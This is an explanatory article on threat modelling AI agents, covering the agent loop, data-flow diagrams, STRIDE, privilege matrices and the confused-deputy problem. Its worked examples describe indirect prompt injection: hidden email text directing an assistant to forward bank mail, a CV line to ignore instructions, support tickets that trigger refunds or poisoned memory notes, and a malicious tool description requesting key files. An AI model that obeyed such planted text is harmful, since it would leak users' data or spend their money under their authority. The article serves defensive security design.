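# Threat modelling of AI agents: data-flow diagrams, privilege matrices and who can write to each input

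## What an AI agent is and what a threat model of one sets out to find

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that reads a customer record, sends a message or runs a command on a computer. A threat model of an agent is a written analysis of how somebody could use the agent to cause harm. It identifies what text reaches the model, who could have written that text, what the agent can do after reading it, and whose authority the agent uses. Security engineers were modelling threats to ordinary software long before agents existed, and most of their techniques carry over. The new difficulty is that text an agent reads, such as a sentence in a stranger's email, can determine which function it calls next.

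### The agent loop

The word "agent" has had many meanings, and the software developer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions of it from readers on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Understanding this loop is important because every attack on an agent passes through it.

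OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the steps that Codex, the company's coding agent, follows, and other agents work in much the same way. The program first assembles a text, which typically holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user without requesting a tool call.

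It matters for security that the model in this loop only produces text. The surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions, using whatever account, key or login somebody gave it. Privilege means what the identity behind an action may read, change or send. An agent that works through its owner's mail account has the owner's privilege over that account, even if nothing in the model's input identifies the owner.

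Text also accumulates in the context window as an agent works. Engineers use "context window" to mean the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can handle in one call and, more loosely, the text that fills that space. The second sense is the useful one for a threat model. It covers everything the model reads at one step: instructions, user messages, retrieved documents, tool results and any stored memory. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A web page that the agent fetched on its third call may therefore still be in the context window, alongside the user's request, when the model chooses its thirtieth call, unless the program has removed it.

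### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Software developers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name and the database runs it. Developers have been able to prevent this for decades by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database engine can never treat the value as a command.

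No equivalent cure exists for language models because they do not handle commands and values separately. A model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model processes it as the same kind of text as the recruiter's instruction and may act on both.

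Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping outside material in labels, training models to give priority to the developer's and the user's instructions, and running detectors over incoming text. These measures help, but David C describes them all as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, likewise says that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries inside the token sequence. A label changes how likely a model is to obey a piece of text, but it does not rule obedience out as the separation in a database does.

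### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Perez and Ribeiro showed in 2022 that a user could divert applications built on GPT-3 from their assigned task or make them reveal their hidden instructions.

In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that earlier researchers had assumed the user was prompting the model, and asked, "what if it is not the user prompting?" They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see them.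 They compared a model processing text it retrieves from outside to a computer executing a stranger's code.

They also sorted the ways planted text arrives. An attacker can leave it on a public page and wait for a search to find it, or email it to the victim. Another route has features of both forms: a user copies a passage from a website without noticing that it contains instructions, and pastes it into the chat. The text enters through the user's own message, but a stranger wrote it. A threat model therefore has to record the channel and the author separately, because knowing the channel is not enough to identify the author.

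In late 2026, older attacks and even human attackers rarely beat the strongest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) still calls the problem "quite far from solved", because its automated attackers succeeded against every model tested when the defences outside the model were switched off. Results are worse across a broader and weaker set of models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in material that agents met while working through 40 computing tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if it influenced what the agent did or decided. The mean success rate over 19 models was 19.6%, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Some of those models were years old, so the mean is a poor guide to the best current products. For a threat model, the exact rate matters less than the fact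 that it is above zero, because an attacker whose first email fails can send another.

Security engineers therefore generally plan for the worst case. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, recommends treating the model as a potential attacker within the system, because anyone who can submit data to it, directly or indirectly, can influence its behaviour. David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with the model's tools. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the older security term for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

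A threat model of an agent is meant to show what a successful attack could reach, so it assumes that the agent will follow planted instructions. This overstates the danger, because a well-trained language model refuses most such instructions, and some of the listed attacks would rarely work. Analysts can estimate how likely each attack is afterwards. Those estimates will change with every new language model, but what the agent's tools can reach stays the same until somebody redesigns the agent.

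### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which fifteen practitioners and researchers wrote in 2020, is a widely shared starting point for threat modelling. It defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. It organises the work around four questions that Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, first set out in a textbook.

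The first question is "What are we working on?" The answer describes the system's users, its components, the data it holds and the places where trust changes. For an agent, the description has to include every source of text. Developers can easily miss some because they tend to think of the chat box as the input and everything else as background.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" Security teams often work through it with a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six types of threat. In many threats involving an agent, somebody writes a text, the model reads it, and the program then does something the writer could not have done alone.

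A team might answer "What are we going to do about it?" by removing a tool, narrowing an account's rights, requiring a person's approval before certain actions, or accepting the risk.

The last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, leaves out "enough", but the word suits agents well. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, a language model behaves probabilistically, so testing can give only statistical assurance about it. An engineer can say what share of attacks a model resisted but cannot promise that it will resist the next one. The rest of the agent is ordinary software and allows firmer answers, such as a yes or no on whether a given account can send mail outside the company.

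An asset is anything worth protecting, such as private messages, passwords, source code, money or the computing time that the agent uses. An input surface is any place from which text can enter the context window. Some input surfaces are obvious, such as a chat box or an inbox, but others are less so. Nguyen and colleagues planted instructions in file names, configuration files and terminal output, as well as in the contents of documents. A writer is a person or system able to put text on an input surface. Writers include the developer, the user and anyone who can name a file that the agent will later list.

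### A mail assistant, and the question of who wrote the text

Suppose an assistant has two tools: one reads its owner's mailbox and the other sends mail from the owner's account. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages, which include a delivery notice from an unknown sender. The sender has added text below the notice that the mail program does not display. It asks AI assistants to find the latest message from the bank and send it to an address given in the text.

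The assistant calls its reading tool. The program fetches the messages, including the hidden text, and adds them to the context window, which already contains the owner's request. If the model treats the hidden text as part of its task, its next output is a call to the sending tool. The program executes that call with the owner's credentials and sends out the bank's message.

UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* use nearly the same case, except that the command deletes files instead of sending mail, and they stress that the user made no mistake. Greshake and colleagues had already named mail assistants as a target in 2023, adding that a planted message could spread between mailboxes by making the assistant forward copies of it.

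A security reviewer who looks only for dishonest users will pass this system, because the user is honest. She logged in with her own password and made a reasonable request. The mail server also worked as intended, since it is meant to accept messages from strangers.

The reviewer can instead ask who could have written the text in the context window when the assistant called the sending tool. The developer wrote the standing instructions and the owner wrote the request, but anyone who knows the email address could have written the rest. The reviewer has then found that a person with no rights over the account can get text into the context window of a model whose program sends mail in the owner's name.

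Asking who can write to the agent's inputs is also more useful to an engineer than asking whether the owner is honest, because the answer changes when the design changes. If the server accepts mail only from inside the company, the only possible writers are the owner's colleagues and whoever wrote the text those colleagues forward. If the sending tool can address only the owner, strangers can still write to the inbox but have far less to gain by it. Neither change affects the owner's honesty. The question about writers also covers dishonest users. In a customer-service agent, the customer is one of the writers, so the reviewer asks what the agent could do after reading the customer's text.

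David C passes on a rule of thumb that came out of an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to the level of that party. A stranger isn't allowed to send mail as the owner, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's mail shouldn't be able to either. The rule is simple, but taken literally it would stop the assistant from answering any outside message on its own, which is a large part of why people want one. It probably works better as a test than as a design. It shows where the writer's privileges differ from the agent's, and somebody then has to decide what to do about each difference.

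### The three working documents

The Threat Modeling Manifesto advises against searching for one perfect representation of a system, because different representations reveal different problems. For an agent, a security team can divide the work among three documents.

The data-flow diagram shows the outside parties, the processes, the data stores and the flows between them, with lines marking where data passes between parts under different control. For the mail assistant, it would show strangers' messages entering through the mail server and ending up in the same context window as the owner's request. The privilege matrix is a table that lists each of the agent's tools with the data it can touch, the identity it acts under, how far its effects reach, and whether a person must approve its use. The mail assistant's matrix has two rows, and the row for the sending tool shows that it acts as the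 owner, can reach any address and needs no approval.

The list of triples combines the other two. Each triple names a writer, an action the agent can take after reading that writer's text, and the privilege level of the action. In one triple for the mail assistant, the writer is anyone who knows the address, the action is sending the contents of a private message to any recipient, and the privilege level is the owner's full sending rights.

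## Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries of an agent

A data-flow diagram for threat modelling uses five kinds of symbol. A rectangle is a person, company or system that the team does not control. A circle is a process (running code). Two parallel lines are a data store, such as a file or a database. An arrow is a flow of data from one of these to another, and a dotted line is a trust boundary. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, the diagrams came from a 1970s software design technique, and no formal standard defines their shapes. Security engineers at Microsoft adopted them around 2000 and added the dotted line.

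Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, gives two reasons for using data-flow diagrams. Engineers find them easy to understand, and the diagrams follow data, as a great many attacks on software do. He describes a trust boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again* adds that a boundary can also separate two components with equal privileges if one does not trust the other.

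*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's magazine for developers, gives some useful rules for drawing data-flow diagrams. Every data store needs somebody who writes to it or reads from it, because data does not appear from nowhere. Data also cannot pass directly from a person to a disk, so the diagram needs a process between them. The article's example is a system that collects sales figures from salespeople's laptops. The first diagram contained a database that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned a reader. The corrected diagram shows the laptops as outside parties, because an attacker who controls a laptop can send anything without using the company's program.

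### A customer-support agent

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an agent. Anyone can describe a problem on the shop's public web form, which requires no login, and the form saves the text as a ticket. A staff member then opens an internal chat and asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The harness assembles the context window from the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), the notes in the agent's memory, the staff member's message and the ticket. The model can then request five tools:

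- `search_articles` returns help articles that match a query.
- `read_customer` returns a customer's record, with the name, address, past orders and a delivery note.
- `post_reply` publishes an answer on the ticket and emails it to whoever filled in the form.
- `issue_refund` instructs the payment provider to return the money for an order.
- `save_memory` stores a note that the harness loads into every later conversation.

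Text reaches the context window from six input surfaces.

| Input surface | Route into the context window | Boundary on the route |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers release a file, and the harness loads it | Development system to live service |
| Staff chat | A staff member logs in and types | Staff computer to company server |
| Ticket text | Web form, ticket store, harness | Public internet to company |
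| Customer records | Account page or order system, customer database, `read_customer` | Customer's account to company, for the fields that customers edit |
| Help articles | Editing page, article store, `search_articles` | Editor's account to article store |
| Memory | `save_memory`, memory store, harness | None, if the store sits on the harness's own server |

Data also crosses boundaries on the way out. A reply goes to a stranger on the public internet, and a refund request goes to another company. If the shop rents its language model, every call to the model crosses a boundary too. The tools sit behind another boundary because they hold the logins for the customer database and the payment provider, which nobody outside the shop should be able to use. The diagram has roughly twenty elements, not counting the arrows. Shostack put the typical Microsoft diagram at between 10 and 150 elements.

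### STRIDE, by element and by interaction

The diagram shows what the team is working on, and Microsoft's engineers apply the STRIDE checklist to it to find out what can go wrong. STRIDE is slightly older than their use of the diagrams. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) defined its six types of threat for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*, which has examples from Windows and Office but no data-flow diagram. The article ran in an internal journal and, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade. Microsoft published later versions of its method in books, including Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder's *Threat Modeling* (2004).

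At first the company asked teams to look at their diagrams and brainstorm. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, reports that brainstorming works much better with some structure, and his chart pairs each threat with the security property it breaks. Hernan and colleagues list which threats apply to which diagram symbols. The table below combines the two and adds an example from the support agent.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Where to look for it | Example in the support agent |
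|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Outside parties, processes | Somebody fills in the form under a customer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows | An intruder rewrites a help article |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Outside parties, processes | A staff member denies having asked for a refund |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows | A reply contains another customer's address |
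| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, stores, flows | Thousands of junk tickets use up the budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Processes | A ticket's author obtains a refund that only staff may grant |

This is STRIDE per element. The reviewer takes each symbol in turn and asks about each threat listed for it. The method is thorough but rather noisy. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and says that many of them are not meaningful. The support agent's five stores give 15 entries, and its five tools, drawn as processes, give another 30. The table is also limited by its origin in an unpublished analysis of reported vulnerabilities. Shostack says that it concentrates on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and he suggests that other organisations might extend or replace it.

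STRIDE per interaction analyses pairs of connected components, whereas STRIDE per element analyses each component in isolation (*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, 2018). The per-interaction variant has a larger table of threats, and Shostack calls it "too complex to use without a reference chart handy" (quoted in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, 2022).

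Both methods can miss a planted instruction. Suppose a stranger's ticket contains text telling AI assistants to refund a certain order. A reviewer who checks the ticket store for tampering finds nothing wrong, because the public is supposed to write tickets. A reviewer who checks `issue_refund` finds that only the harness can call it, as intended. A per-interaction reviewer does better, because she examines the ticket store and the harness together and may notice that the harness is reading a stranger's words. But the harm occurs between the harness and the refund tool, and neither pair on its own shows that a stranger's text can lead to a refund.

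STRIDE covers this attack under elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of that category include a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user because it fails to take on the user's lower rights first. This is the confused deputy problem, and it describes the support agent well, but the threat is hard to find on the diagram.

### What an agent adds to an ordinary diagram

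An ordinary web application also takes in strangers' text and holds privileged logins, but its developers decide in advance which function can run after which. In the support agent, the arrows between the harness, the model and the tools form a loop, and the model's output determines which tool runs next, so the developers cannot predict the order. A reviewer therefore has to assume that once a ticket is in the context window, any of the five tools could run, in any order and more than once.

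Memory extends the loop across conversations. In *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, Schneider points out that a summary written by one user on Tuesday can become context for another on Friday. In the shop, a stranger's ticket might lead the model to save a note that small refunds need no checking. Staff close the ticket, but the note enters every later conversation, alongside other people's tickets. The diagram shows one arrow into the memory store and one out, but not the days between them or that the note's wording came from a public web form.

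Tool descriptions are input too, since the harness puts them in the context window. The shop's developers wrote all five descriptions and ship them with the system prompt, so the descriptions and the prompt can share one surface. An agent that connects to somebody else's tools needs a separate surface for their descriptions. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Schneider's example is a tool that supposedly checks a software project for outdated components. Its description also includes an instruction to read the project's password and key files and pass their contents to the tool, with an audit requirement given as the reason. The supplier can also replace a harmless description with one like this after the customer has approved the tool.

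The largest difference is in the context window, where the system prompt from inside the company and the ticket from outside it merge into one sequence of tokens. The diagram doesn't show this, because several arrows entering one circle are common in data-flow diagrams.

A reasonable convention is to apply the rule of thumb about dropping privileges to the diagram, treating the model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the context window and drawing another trust boundary between the model and the tools. Schneider applies the same principle to agents that exchange messages, trusting each one only as much as the worst input it has received. With this boundary, a refund request crosses from an untrusted zone to reach the tools, so the reviewer has a reason to ask what checks it there. Like the rule of thumb, the convention is strict, and it treats even the calls that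 the staff member wanted as suspect.

### Zones, layers and a seventh letter

Several people have adapted these methods for agents, and their adaptations are good at showing different things. Schneider divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. He treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. He trusts nothing in the input zone, including tool descriptions, and no instructions in the context window. He gives a tool call only the trust that the current task requires.

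The zones show the path of an attack. The planted note about refunds starts as a ticket in the input zone, influences the model's planning, triggers `save_memory` in the tool zone, is stored in the memory zone and returns to planning in a later conversation. The fifth zone is empty for the support agent because it works alone. Schneider illustrates that zone with a customer-service system of four agents. One talks to customers, another looks up information, a third changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor approves and logs actions. A customer hides an instruction in a ticket, the agent that talks to customers passes it on as context, and the agent with access to money acts on it. The supervisor logs the change as legitimate because every message followed the protocol. Reviewing each agent separately would probably miss that the most exposed agent could reach the most powerful one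 through ordinary messages.

MAESTRO is better at showing missing parts. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides the technology around an agent into seven layers:

- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and observability, which covers testing and monitoring
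- security and compliance, which cuts across the others
- the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

Huang lists threats for each layer, and some involve things missing from the support agent's diagram. Under observability, for example, he warns that logs and monitoring dashboards can expose sensitive information. The support agent's harness presumably logs its tool calls, so customers' addresses would be in a log store that the diagram omits. MAESTRO is less helpful for showing who wrote a text, because a customer record belongs to the data operations layer whether the shop or the customer filled in the field. Schneider uses the layers at the end of a review to check for parts he has overlooked.

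In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add an A to the STRIDE checklist for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. Their software reads a diagram as an image and proposes threats for its components, and they trained and tested its image-reading models on about 1,200 machine-generated diagrams. The extra letter prompts reviewers to think about the model, which is useful for a team that has never threat-modelled an agent. However, the new category overlaps with the existing ones. The planted refund instruction, for example, is now both an agent-specific attack and an elevation of privilege, and a reviewer can't tell from either label that the text came through the web form.

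The zones are the closest fit for working out who can write to each input, because they start where text enters and follow it. They still need a data-flow diagram, so Schneider's first step is to draw the components, the flows between them and the trust boundaries.

### What the diagrams leave out

Researchers criticised data-flow diagrams before agents became common. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, say the diagrams are simple and quick to draw but argue that they lack four sorts of information. First, the diagrams' security concepts are vague. A trust boundary can mean a difference in privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, or a group of machines on one network. Second, the diagrams describe data only by labels on arrows, so they do not show how sensitive it is or whether a program will treat it as code. Third, they omit what a system relies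 on from lower layers, such as an encrypted connection. Fourth, they do not properly show which machine runs which process.

Sion and colleagues illustrate the point about code with SQL injection, because a data-flow diagram cannot show whether a program keeps commands and values separate. This point is most relevant to agents, which cannot reliably separate the two. A reviewer can therefore reasonably treat every arrow that carries text into the context window as possible code.

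Authority and sequence are harder to show in the diagram. The arrow from `issue_refund` to the payment provider does not show whether the refund is issued under the staff member's authority or the agent's own. The arrows also do not show the order of events, since Microsoft's guidance says they represent the flow of data, not the flow of code. Both usually matter in an attack on an agent, because the attacker's text arrives first and the agent then acts on it under someone else's authority.

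Shostack answered the critique in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He recommends the paper but objects to the word "enough", because different organisations need different things from a diagram. He also proposes a fourth meaning for the trust boundary, as a separation, by some control, between principals (the people or programs that hold rights). This definition is demanding and works well for agents, because whoever draws the boundary has to name the control. Inside the context window, only the model's training and any labels the harness adds separate the ticket's author from the developers, so drawing a boundary there would be misleading.

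Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, including Shostack and Sion, give a more constructive reply in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (2020). They accept that the diagrams' limited meaning makes them hard to reason about, but warn that enriching them would endanger the simplicity that makes people use them. Instead, they leave the diagram plain and read it beside other models of the system's users and requirements. They found tainted flows this way in a pilot study. The same approach suits an agent. The diagram can stay small enough to draw in a meeting if the privilege matrix records authority and the triples connect incoming text with the action that follows.

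### Attacks in several steps, and flows inside a boundary

Schneider mainly objects to how people use the diagrams. In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), a longer written account of his method, he imagines a component-by-component review of an email assistant. The mailbox requires a login, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, access to the model is restricted and the tools check permissions. Every component passes, but a planted email can still make the assistant send out private data, because the system allows each step of the attack.

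The support agent has the same weakness. An attacker can submit a ticket that mentions a late parcel but also contains an instruction to look up another customer and quote her address. The form is meant to accept tickets, `read_customer` is allowed to read customers' records, and `post_reply` replies only to the ticket's author, but together they can send a customer's address to a stranger.

Microsoft's engineers knew about this limitation. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote in 1999 that some attacks have several steps, with one minor break-in leading to another. Hernan and colleagues concede that they cannot show that individually safe components remain safe when combined, and add that threats often appear only when systems are joined. Agents make the problem more common because they join their components in a new order for each task.

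One remedy is to review attack paths as well as individual components. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the steps that would achieve it, marking where the attacker needs every step and where any one is enough. For the stolen address, the tree has four necessary steps: the stranger's text enters the context window, the model follows it, `read_customer` returns a record unrelated to the ticket, and `post_reply` sends the contents out. Preventing any one of them stops the attack. Developers are least able to guarantee that they can prevent the second step, but they can easily prevent the third, for instance by limiting `read_customer` to the customer whose ticket is open.

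Shostack (2014) had already organised a set of such trees by STRIDE per element in *Threat Trees*. Some evidence also favours working by scenario. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with a scenario-based variant at two automotive organisations. Participants found equal numbers of threats with both methods but twice as many high-priority ones with the variant, though only 15 people took part. Schneider presents his own method as an addition to STRIDE, which he still recommends for individual components.

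However, trees built on a component review can miss the same threats the review missed. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, modelled a healthcare system in which an agent answers questions using patient records, clinical databases and outside services such as translation. They drew eight trust boundaries: user, healthcare platform, external resources, orchestrator, language-model interaction, external communication, model management and data logging. They treated flows that crossed a boundary as potential attack paths and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure "due to mutual trust".

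The orchestrator shows what this assumption can hide. It contains a planner that prepares prompts for the model, an executor that calls other systems, and a data pipeline that stores intermediate results. Suppose a translation service returns text containing a hidden instruction. A reviewer would examine the text where it crosses the boundary into the orchestrator. But if the pipeline stores the text and the planner later retrieves it, that second movement happens inside the boundary, so under the assumption nobody examines it. Even if the pipeline software is trustworthy, the text still came from an outside company and should be treated as untrusted.

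Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees recover part of this. They organise the trees around three goals (interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access). In one of their scenarios, a hidden instruction from an outside source leads to a recommendation for a drug the patient should not take. But they build the trees from the threats identified in the component review, so the trees may have no branch for a flow that was skipped in that review.

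Hernan and colleagues considered whether to analyse flows that stay inside a trust boundary in their sales database. They wrote that a strict theorist would ignore such a flow, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They chose to analyse the inner flow, but gave it less attention than the exposed one. For an agent, that ranking can be wrong, because an inner flow may carry text from the most exposed surface in the system.

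The dotted line missing from the memory row of the table belongs on the arrow from the support agent's memory store to the harness. Most people would draw one box around both, because they run on the same server with the same privileges. Security engineers who track tainted data would instead mark every arrow that carries outsiders' text, and keep the mark when the text passes through the model or a store. On the shop's diagram, the mark starts at the web form, passes through the ticket store, the context window and `save_memory`, and comes back out of the memory store into every later conversation.

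## Listing the agent's tools and the privileges behind them

The privilege matrix lists what each of the support agent's tool calls can do and whose authority it uses, since the data-flow diagram leaves out both. It comes from the access matrix, which operating-system designers have used since the early 1970s to describe who may do what inside a computer.

### The access matrix and least privilege

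Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a computer as a set of objects that need protecting, such as files, and a set of domains, which are contexts with different powers. Each user's account can be a domain, and so can a program with special rights. The access matrix *A* has a row for each domain and a column for each object. The entry *A*(*i*, *j*) lists what domain *i* may do to object *j*, such as read it or write to it. Part of the online shop's matrix might look like this:

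| Domain | Customer records | Tickets | Refunds | Agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket's author | None | Write | None | None |
| Staff member | Read | Read, reply | Issue | None |
| Agent | Read | Read, reply | Issue | Write |

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a rule for filling in the entries. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

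Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because its job changes from one request to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of summarising a software repository's open issues, which takes two read-only tools. The same agent might have to change code an hour later, so a fixed set of rights that covers every task is too large for most of them. Ordinary software has this problem too. The paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more rights than they needed.

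### Hardy's compiler

A program can use only the permissions in its row of the access matrix and still do harm on somebody else's behalf. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it store them in a file in its own directory, Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,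 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. He also points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. He concludes that the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file.

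The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It works for the staff member who opened the chat, but it also has the shop's logins for the customer database and the payment provider. When the model requests a refund, the payment provider receives a valid login, which doesn't show whether the staff member or the ticket prompted the request. The agent is a worse case than the compiler because a ticket's author can influence which tool runs and what it does, while Tymshare's customer could supply only a file name.

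*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The paper distinguishes the chain of people and programs that delegated authority from the path the content took, and argues that a check on a tool call has to consider both. The payment provider checks only the chain of delegation when it accepts the login.

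Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. He could not give it one for the billing file, because he would not have one. In the shop, the staff member could select an order in the chat, and the harness could then give `issue_refund` a token for that order alone. Text in a ticket might still lead the model to request a refund, but only for that order.

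### The columns of a privilege matrix

An entry such as "read" or "issue" is too brief for reviewing an agent. The privilege matrix expands the agent's row of the access matrix into one line per tool, with six columns.

The first column names an operation, such as reading a record, because a service's name is too broad. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), notes that searching tickets, changing records and sending external messages carry different risks even when one service offers all three. The second column lists all the data the tool can reach, including data it rarely uses.

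The third column records whose identity the tool uses. If it uses the user's identity, it can do no more than she can, and the logs record its actions under her name. If the agent has its own account, the team can restrict or close that account without affecting anyone else. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends this arrangement with temporary credentials. The weakest choice is usually a shared service account, a single login for several programs, because it needs enough rights for all of them and its logs may not show which one acted. Old credentials make any of these arrangements riskier. SANS's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026), a talk announcement, cites a survey in which 74% of organisations ran agents that needed their own credentials. It adds that 92% did not replace those credentials even every 90 days.

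The remaining columns record whether data can leave the company, whether the action is reversible, and who approves it. Reading a record changes nothing in the database, but OpenAI notes that a disclosure is not always reversible. An approver also needs to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a request to "use the payment service" contains very little of this information.

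Suppose the shop's developers connected the five tools in the quickest way they could. The matrix would look like this:

| Tool and operation | Data reached | Identity used | Can data leave? | Can anyone undo it? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_articles`: read help articles | All published articles | Agent's own account | No | Nothing to undo | Nobody |
| `read_customer`: read a record | Any customer's name, address, orders and delivery note | Shared database account | Only to the model's supplier, if the shop rents the model | Not if somebody then discloses the data | Nobody |
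| `post_reply`: publish and email an answer | Anything in the context window | Agent's own account | Yes, to the ticket's author | No | Nobody |
| `issue_refund`: return money | Any order | Shared account with the payment provider | Order details go to the provider | Not reliably | Nobody |
| `save_memory`: store a note | Anything in the context window | Agent's own account | Not directly, but later conversations receive it | Staff can delete the note, but not undo its effects | Nobody |

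No tool uses the identity of the staff member who started the conversation, so a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could ask the agent for one and get it. The last column shows a more serious problem. OpenAI recommends finding the most serious outcome that an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. For this agent, that could be a refund on every order in the shop.

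### Configured and effective permission

The privilege matrix should record effective permissions, which are what the credentials allow when the agent runs. These can differ from the configured permissions stated in the settings and tool descriptions, so a matrix filled in from the settings can be wrong. An attacker who controls the agent gets the effective permissions.

Suppose the developers describe `read_customer` as a tool that reads one record, but its database account was created for the order system and can also change and delete records. As long as the tool sends a fixed query with a customer number in it, the agent can't use those extra rights. If a developer later lets the model write its own queries, the agent can delete customer records even though nobody changed a permission.

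In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes a similar problem with passwords. A company can keep a password away from the model and have a separate program add it to each web request. But if the model writes the rest of the request, an attacker could make the model send it, password included, to an address the attacker chooses. McKerchar recommends sealed tools, in which the address and format are fixed and the model supplies only a few values.

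Cloud platforms can also give a tool more rights than its description suggests. According to AWS, the permissions of an agent's execution role, the identity under which its program runs, apply to everything the agent does. Developers cannot narrow the role for a single call in the runtime settings, but they can request temporary credentials with fewer rights or give each tool connection its own credentials. If they do neither, a tool that searches help articles may run with rights that only the refund tool needs.

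A tool's effective permissions can change after a review. OpenAI warns that a read-only connection may gain a write operation in an update, and that an issued token can keep working after somebody revokes the credential behind it. The most reliable check is to use the tool's credential in a test copy of the system to try operations the tool should not perform.

Even an accurate record of effective permission does not show what the organisation meant to allow. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract that nobody asked it to sign.

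### Why a system prompt does not limit privilege

A system prompt instruction to use `read_customer` only for the customer whose ticket is open does not change the privilege matrix. The database account can still read every record, and the instruction is only text in the same context window as the ticket.

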